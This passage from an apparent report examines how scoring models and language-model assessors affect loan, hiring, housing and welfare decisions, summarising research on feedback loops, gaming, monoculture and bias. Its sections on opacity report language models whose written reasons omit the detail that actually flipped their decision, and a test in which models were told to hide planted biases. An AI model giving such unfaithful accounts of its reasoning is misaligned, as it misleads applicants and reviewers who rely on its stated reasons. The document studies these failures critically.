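The first model makes the second group riskier than predicted. If the bank keeps retraining on the latest results, it reaches the stable model, whose predictions are exactly right for the population it helped create. The optimal model's predictions are off by five points for both groups, yet it has the lowest average squared error because it makes people's behaviour easier to predict. A developer who judged the three models only by that error would choose the optimal model, which pushes the groups furthest apart.

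Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always reaches a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β how sensitive training is to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. The proof assumes that the same model always produces the same population, regardless of which models came before. This may not hold for real borrowers, since someone who has defaulted doesn't recover as soon as the bank changes its model.

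The proof also assumes that the bank learns everyone's outcome, including the people it refused. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) showed that without this assumption, retraining can go as wrong as the model allows, even if people never change their behaviour. In its deliberately extreme example, every applicant would repay, but the bank lends only to the 10% who have a certain feature. Because the bank sees repayments only from people with that feature, each retraining gives the feature the greatest weight the developers allow. A model trained on all the applicants would give it no weight.

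Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range for how likely each refused applicant was to repay, based on similar people whom the bank accepted, and then train the model for the worst case in that range. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this came closer than any rival method to the model that full information would have produced. But the range depends on how quickly repayment rates change as applicants become less alike, which can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. In the main simulation, the researchers supplied the correct figure. To estimate it instead, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random.

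### When a loan lowers a borrower's score

It may seem obvious that lending to more people in a disadvantaged group helps the group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that it can do the opposite. They assumed that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If p is her chance of repaying, the expected change is

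75p − 150(1 − p).

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose 15 points.

A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Without further constraints, it therefore makes only loans that raise the borrower's expected score. In a simulation using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, the bank had to lend to equal shares of Black and white applicants. It lent to so many Black applicants with poor chances of repaying that Black applicants' average score fell.

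When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a good loan, the bank lent more cautiously, and the same rule did not reduce the average. A different rule, which required equal lending rates among people who would repay, did not reduce the average in either case.

These results depend on the assumption that a refusal does the applicant no harm. A person who needs a car to get to work might reasonably accept an expected loss of 15 points to get a loan. The model also covers only one step ahead and only group averages. Studies of what happens after bad credit records are removed confirm part of this reasoning, that a bad record can itself keep people from getting credit or work, but they don't test the 75- and 150-point figures. The researchers also found that equal lending rules are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating a group's ability to repay.

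### Gaming the score

People may also change the things a score measures without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict. The study of this problem is called strategic classification, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and Hardt and colleagues in 2016. In a typical model, the institution announces its rule, and each person decides whether a better result is worth the effort or expense of altering their record.

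Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 620, a loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and each point costs $10 to fake. Anyone with a true score between 570 and 620 can then profit by faking enough points to qualify. A bank that foresees this will raise its threshold to 670, which keeps out everyone whose true score is below 620. But applicants with true scores between 620 and 670, who deserve a loan, now have to pay for fake points to get one, and the bank rejects those who stay honest.

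Some people respond to a score by becoming safer borrowers, and others by gaming it. A customer who pays down her credit card out of savings has probably become a safer borrower, while one who pays it down with an unreported loan from a friend has not, though the score may rise by the same amount for both. Perdomo and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of performative prediction, so their results on retraining apply to it too. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that performative prediction does not model people's motives and assumes only that the population responds smoothly to changes in the model. A hard threshold makes that assumption doubtful, since an applicant has a good reason to fake an improvement when ten points short but none when 100 points short.

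Field evidence on gaming is limited. Chinese cities' rule books show that residents could buy points with donations, but not how many did so.

### When everyone uses the same model

A person wrongly refused by one bank can try another, but this may not help if both use the same score. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) mentions this danger, but the theorem people cite it for shows that a shared ranking can make hiring worse on average, even if the ranking is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

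In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. If both use the same algorithm's ranking, the second firm hires the next available person on it, even if the algorithm has overrated that person. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it assesses the remaining candidates afresh. This can improve hiring overall more than a small gain in accuracy would, yet each firm still does better for itself by using the algorithm. A sufficiently accurate algorithm, however, would improve hiring even if every firm used it.

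*Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper, measures lock-out by dividing the share of people refused everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. If two lenders each refuse 20% of applicants independently, 4% get no loan. If both use the same model and threshold, 20% get no loan, and the ratio is 5.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in real decisions, using data from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about one in 6,000. That comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions,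 but the researchers also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain. In an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

This is good evidence that software from one vendor tends to reject the same people. One reason may be that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a single bad session could count against her with several employers. The study doesn't show that the rejections were mistaken, because the researchers did not test whether the games predict performance at work. However, when they ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one.

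Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that people worry too much about lock-out. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share a model. Sharing a model only changes which ten. The argument works well for jobs and vacant homes, whose number is roughly fixed. It is weaker for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone above its threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds, a person is more likely to succeed somewhere if the models differ.

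A more serious objection is that a shared model wastes information. Using several different models can help correct the mistakes of each, and makes it more likely that unfamiliar kinds of candidates get a chance. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) found that, with many firms, separate methods can select much better candidates even if each is noisier than the shared one. It also found that people who apply widely gain much more when methods differ. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concluded that shared advice poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it modelled.

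### Accuracy when there is too little to go round

Better models are usually the proposed cure for unfair scores. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that when very few people can get help, a more accurate ranking makes the groups' chances less equal. They assume that need follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread but different averages. Let D be the chance of selection in the needier group divided by the chance in the other. When help is very scarce,

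D grows in proportion to e^(t × ρ × Δ).

Here t is the score needed to get help, which rises with scarcity, ρ is the accuracy of the ranking, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect), and Δ is the gap in average need.

In their simulation of 20,000 people, the gap was half a standard deviation. The table gives each group's chance of selection under those assumptions, with the needier group first.

| Share of people who get help | Very noisy ranking (ρ = 0.2) | Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) |
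|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% and 48% | 60% and 40% |
| 5% | 5.5% and 4.5% | 7.4% and 2.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% and 0.9% | 1.6% and 0.4% |

A perfect ranking makes the needier group 1.5 times as likely as the other group to be selected when half the people get help, and about four times as likely when only 1% do. A noisy ranking keeps the groups' chances close whatever share of people get help, because it is partly random.

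Whether that lottery is fairer depends on what the score measures and what selection leads to. If the score measures need correctly, the perfect ranking helps the neediest 5%, while the noisy one reaches only about one in ten of them, which few people would call an improvement. If part of the gap comes from biased records, a more precise ranking reproduces the bias more closely. And if selection leads to a fraud investigation rather than help, the group with higher scores suffers.

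Moon and colleagues also tested the idea on real records from a Toronto child welfare agency and an American cancer registry. They had a language model read caseworkers' notes to score the risk of 583 families known to the agency. In the registry, if 5% of patients could get help, a model predicting breast cancer deaths would select 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. Black patients had a higher average predicted risk, so a doctor may want this gap.

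In both tests the researchers varied accuracy only by adding random noise to existing scores. The results confirm that noise brings the groups' chances closer together in real data. They don't show what happens when an agency improves its model, which might also change the measured gap between the groups. The researchers also didn't observe any agency using these scores to hand out help.

Moon and Guha reached a similar conclusion about priority rules in an earlier model of a housing queue. When homes were scarce and families came strictly first, refugees were 26% more likely than other people to get one. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults cut that advantage to 13%. They chose this split arbitrarily, and the homes given to single adults would otherwise have gone to families.

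The 26% advantage was a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. Moon and Guha think officials tend to look at the small absolute difference, while people in the queue feel the relative one. But relative gaps can change sharply when resources are scarce. If two groups' chances rise from 40% and 1% to 41% and 2%, the absolute gap stays at 39 points while the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. An agency that reports only one of these figures can make the same policy seem to have little effect on inequality or a large one.

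Moon and colleagues suggest grouping cases into broad bands and drawing lots within each. This makes sense when the score can't reliably distinguish the cases in a band. If the score can distinguish them, drawing lots makes chances more equal, but some people in greater need lose out to people in less need.

### Random checks

Random selection is also the most direct remedy for selective labels. Suppose the welfare office with groups A and B sets aside 100 of its 900 yearly checks for people chosen at random, 50 from each group. It would expect five errors in each group but could easily find three in one and seven in the other, so it should not act on a single year's results. After ten years it would have 500 random checks per group and could estimate each error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. With 300 random checks per group, it could get within 3.4 points in the first year.

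If the model is poor, as Rotterdam's was, random checks find almost as many errors as the model's choices do. In our example they would find just as many, because the groups are identical.

Random loans are harder to justify. Under Liu, Dean and colleagues' assumptions, lending to someone with a 60% chance of repaying would lower her expected score and lose the bank money. A lender could start with applicants just below its threshold, where both risks are smaller, but this would reveal little about people far below it. It could also track refused applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. That doesn't harm applicants, but it leaves out people with no other debts, who are often the people the lender knows least about.

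## Experiments with language models as assessors

A risk model can use only the fields its developers gave it, whereas a language model, the kind of general-purpose AI behind ChatGPT, can read a whole file, including letters and interview transcripts, write reasons for its answer and respond to the applicant's objections. Some agencies already use such models for parts of this work, and researchers have begun to test how the models treat people.

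### Where language models already read people's files

The best-documented government use is in British asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's report from October 2026, describes two Home Office tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country, and all decision-makers have had it since July 2025. The other summarises the applicant's interview, and all caseworkers have had it since April 2026.

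In the Home Office's own pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or left something out. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants about the tools, that later spot checks found a higher error rate, and that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. A sample that small can show how often the tool errs, but it leaves caseworkers to catch almost all the faulty summaries.

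Nevada's employment department has a model draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. Google's software reads the hearing transcript, compares it with earlier cases and the law, and recommends a decision for a human referee to check, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) gives an estimate that this would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the department told The Nevada Independent it had fixed these faults. AP (2026) reported in March that the department was rolling out the tool after poor accuracy had delayed it.

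Private use is harder to establish, because surveys often ask only about "AI", which can include much older kinds of model than language models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a figure of 62% of British companies using AI in hiring, and the US congressional auditor GAO lists credit decisions among the uses of AI in finance, but both may include these older models. *AI in Lending*, a blog by the software vendor LoanPro, describes lenders piloting tools that summarise applications and draft offers for a person to approve. In housing, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that language models already screen tenants' messages and summarise their applications.

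In most of these cases the model summarises or drafts and a person signs the decision. But most experiments have a model decide alone, so they measure the advice the person signing would receive rather than the final outcome.

### One application with one changed detail

Researchers have long sent employers pairs of identical applications under different names. In the largest recent American experiment, applicants with typically white names heard back about two percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name.

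GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations. The older generation consists of a single model, but the newer models' results are consistent enough to show that they don't simply reproduce employers' prejudices.

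The average gaps understate how arbitrary the answers were. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, although its average gap was only 3 points. Most of these differences cancelled out between the groups, but in each case the model still rejected a person under one name and accepted the same person under another.

Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names more than any other model in that test, but it judged mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods harshly. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) showed four small models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications that American lenders had refused. One version gave the true figures for the applicant's neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other gave the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood with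 similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances stayed the same.

For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the applications in their true version and 34.0% in the white version. The model's gap averaged 12 points across states and groups. An employer's audit of a model therefore shows little about how it would treat borrowers.

The mortgage test probably exaggerates what a careful lender would see. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. It also lacked credit scores and savings, so the models had less other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues used a different prompt format from the one the models had learned, and they tested no large models.

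Even within hiring, the direction of the gap depends on what the model is asked to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%, partly because the researchers described women with words like "understanding" and men with words like "technical". When they used the same wording for both, a male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. A company that checked only whom its model shortlists would miss a gap in the model's salary estimates.

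### Telling a model to be fair

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that telling a model to ignore race and sex worked well as a remedy for bias on short invented cases. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that result, then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same fairness instructions in place, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

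Agarwal and colleagues also tried fairness instructions. The table gives the average gap in refusals between minority and white neighbourhoods, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
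| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood halved the largest gap but slightly widened Qwen's. A reminder of anti-discrimination law widened Qwen's gap further, to 6.8 points. Lenders could not have predicted these results from the wording, so they would have to test each instruction on their own models and kinds of case.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. A model turns text into long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over cases about people from each of two groups, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction, u, with length 1. They then replaced each list v with

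v − (v·u − b)u.

v·u measures how far the text lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the groups. After the change, every applicant sits at the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

This method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a customer renting GPT-4o doesn't have. It also removes only the differences someone has thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks corrected for race and sex, so their results don't show how the method would affect age bias.

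### Opacity when the model gives reasons

A language model's written reasons can leave out what changed its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They added or changed one detail in an application, such as a sentence about religion, and looked for cases where the decision flipped. A second model checked whether the written reasoning cited that detail. The researchers called a bias unstated if the reasoning cited the detail in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

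The models showed unstated biases of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often than for others, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing it changed the decision. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often, but did not cite the tone.

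Some decisions may flip by chance, so no single omission proves much. The pattern across thousands of applications is stronger evidence, and Karvonen and Marks found it too. In one of their tests, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but race and sex never appeared in its reasoning.

The mortgage experiment shows what such reasons would look like to a borrower. Among applications refused in both versions, Llama 3.1 8B cited poor collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the loan was the same share of the home's value. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often, although the prompt contained no credit information. Mistral 7B refused both versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of approval rates alone would have cleared it, but for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New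 York it gave the reason "other" in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the white versions.

An unfaithful explanation is harder to notice than a secret formula. OQ, a German borrower who was refused a loan, knew that Schufa was keeping its formula secret, so she could go to court. A borrower who gets three clear paragraphs about her debts has no reason to think anything is missing. She may spend a year paying off debts that didn't decide her case. If she appeals, a reviewer will check the stated reason and find that the debts are real.

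Disclosing the formula wouldn't solve this either. Schufa can rank the data behind a score because its formula gives each item a weight. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a list of reasons.

Outsiders can test the model instead of asking it to explain its decisions. If the bank runs the application again with lower debts and the model still rejects it, the debts were not enough to explain the refusal. The EU court suggested giving customers this kind of comparison. The test works only if someone thinks to change the right detail, so Arcuschin and colleagues had a model suggest details to change. In a trial where they planted biases in the model being tested and told it to hide them, their method found 85% of the biases.

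A model that mentions sensitive details more often is easier to check but not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast frequently commented on an applicant's likely ethnicity, sometimes calling it irrelevant to a loan. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that builds a plausible case for a biased answer from reasoning that points to the right answer before the model gives a different one. Only the second kind contains a contradiction that a careful reader can catch.

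### Appeals and the people who sign off

Language models could make appeals much cheaper. A model could have read Mary Louis's references from past landlords in seconds. It could also have flagged an eviction record whose date of birth didn't match the applicant's, or requested a missing receipt from a Dutch parent before anyone demanded repayment. These are inferences from how older systems failed, and the experiments on matched applications don't test them. The errors in the Home Office's summaries are a reason for caution, since a model that leaves out part of an interview may also leave out the evidence that would win an appeal.

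Nevada's appeals are the closest real example, but the department's measure of success is a weak test. Carson Now reports that the contract requires 90% of decisions to be correct in the judgment of state workers, which leaves a referee to catch the rest. If a ruling really takes five minutes, the referee can check the citations but can hardly reread a hearing transcript. The Nevada Independent's opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* objects that claimants can't opt out and may not know that a model wrote the draft.

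An appeal also needs an assessor that gives the same answer when given the same facts. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues had two small models rank nearly 1,600 homeless households in St. Louis by comparing them in pairs, and ran each model twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings also had almost no relation to the city's official vulnerability scores.

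Pokharel and colleagues kept the records on their own computers for privacy, which limited them to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also didn't give the models the official scoring rules, so the models' disagreement with the official scores is less surprising than their disagreement between runs. Larger models, tested on ten simpler pairs of households, gave consistent answers to most pairs and behaved much like untrained people. If an agency used a model as unstable as the small ones, an applicant could win an appeal, or lose a place she had already been given, just because the model ran again.

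Agencies answer such worries by pointing out that a person signs off on the decision. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with advice from an AI that favoured one race. The highest rate at which they picked the favoured candidates was 90%, whereas people without the AI chose each group equally often. This shows that a human decision-maker can pass on a model's bias almost unchanged.

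*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overruled a hiring test more often made worse hires on average. The review concludes that human oversight is weak evidence of safety unless the people overseeing the system have the time, authority and information to correct it. It recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only the model's prediction, and people who also see the model's reasons and the evidence for them.

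That comparison matters because a model's reasons may make human supervision worse. Wildeman's child welfare workers distrusted bare scores because the scores didn't account for context, but a language model can supply well-written context for a wrong recommendation as well as a right one. It could also answer an applicant's objection with a polite, detailed refusal that persuades her to drop a good case. Both dangers are plausible, given how often people followed the biased AI, but that experiment didn't test written refusals on applicants.

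### Whether different models reject the same people

Bommasani and colleagues' data on one hiring vendor suggested that shared software can shut the same person out of many jobs. Employers might hope to avoid this by choosing models from different companies. Bone and colleagues tested ten models from ten developers on invented candidates for 76 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates for a job. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, and had each model choose 20 times per version. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

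They also compared each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range between demographic groups | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |

If the ten models had decided independently and each had rejected half the candidates, about 1% would have been excluded. So the models clearly agree, but much of this agreement may be correct. When one of two candidates is better, ten perfect assessors would all choose her and exclude the weaker one. Bone and colleagues found that after post-training, the models did rely more on skills, degrees and past job titles that matched the vacancy.

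The age gap is harder to defend. After post-training, nine or more of the ten models rejected 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, although the older and younger versions differed only in name and graduation year. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates during post-training. For one family of models, the researchers traced the change to the step in which developers train a model on example answers. Different companies often use similar examples, which could explain why their models share the bias.

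*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also tend to make the same mistakes. This matters more than agreement on good answers, because an applicant can't count on a second company's model to correct the first. However, each candidate in Bone and colleagues' study applied for only one job, against one rival, so their 17.3% doesn't estimate how many people would find no work.

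The danger would be greater if lenders, landlords and welfare offices all rented the same few models. An update by one developer could then change decisions at all of these institutions on the same day, and no single institution would see the whole effect. This is an inference from the hiring results, and it depends on how much each institution's own rules and records influence its decisions.

### Feedback through the text people write

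A language model could avoid the kind of feedback loop that began in Rotterdam. It can apply a written rule to a claim without training on an agency's past decisions, so it needn't inherit the habits of that agency's investigators. But it still picks up associations from its training text, as the mortgage experiment shows.

But screening applicants with a language model may also give them a reason to write their résumés with the same model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves, even when the content is equally good. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

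Applicants who learn this have good reason to rewrite their résumés with whichever model they think the employer uses. Those who don't know, or who can't afford the best model, fall behind for reasons unrelated to the job. Xu's experiment establishes the preference, but we can only guess how many applicants would respond to it.

Summaries could create another feedback loop. If a model wrongly records in a summary that an asylum seeker contradicted herself, a later model that uses her file may treat the mistake as evidence. An agency could limit the damage by keeping the original transcript in the file and requiring any later assessor to read it.

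### Any sentence can become evidence

Scope creep used to require some effort, as when the Home Office sent its travel data to HMRC. With a language model it can happen without that effort, because the model can use anything in the text it receives, including facts that nobody meant it to consider.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that one language model favoured Spanish speakers for a software job whose description didn't mention languages, and that others favoured loan applicants with better English. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. The models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to comparable, mostly white colleges.

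The same ability can help an applicant, because a model that reads her whole file can take into account a housing voucher that covers most of her rent. The SafeRent Score allegedly ignored such vouchers. But letters and bank statements are also full of data that Germany's new scoring law forbids, such as names and addresses, which are easy to leave out of a formula.

An agency could have one model remove the forbidden details before another assesses the case. Deleting names would not have been enough in Karvonen and Marks's test, because the models could get the same information from the colleges. Deleting the colleges as well would have removed a real qualification from some people's files.
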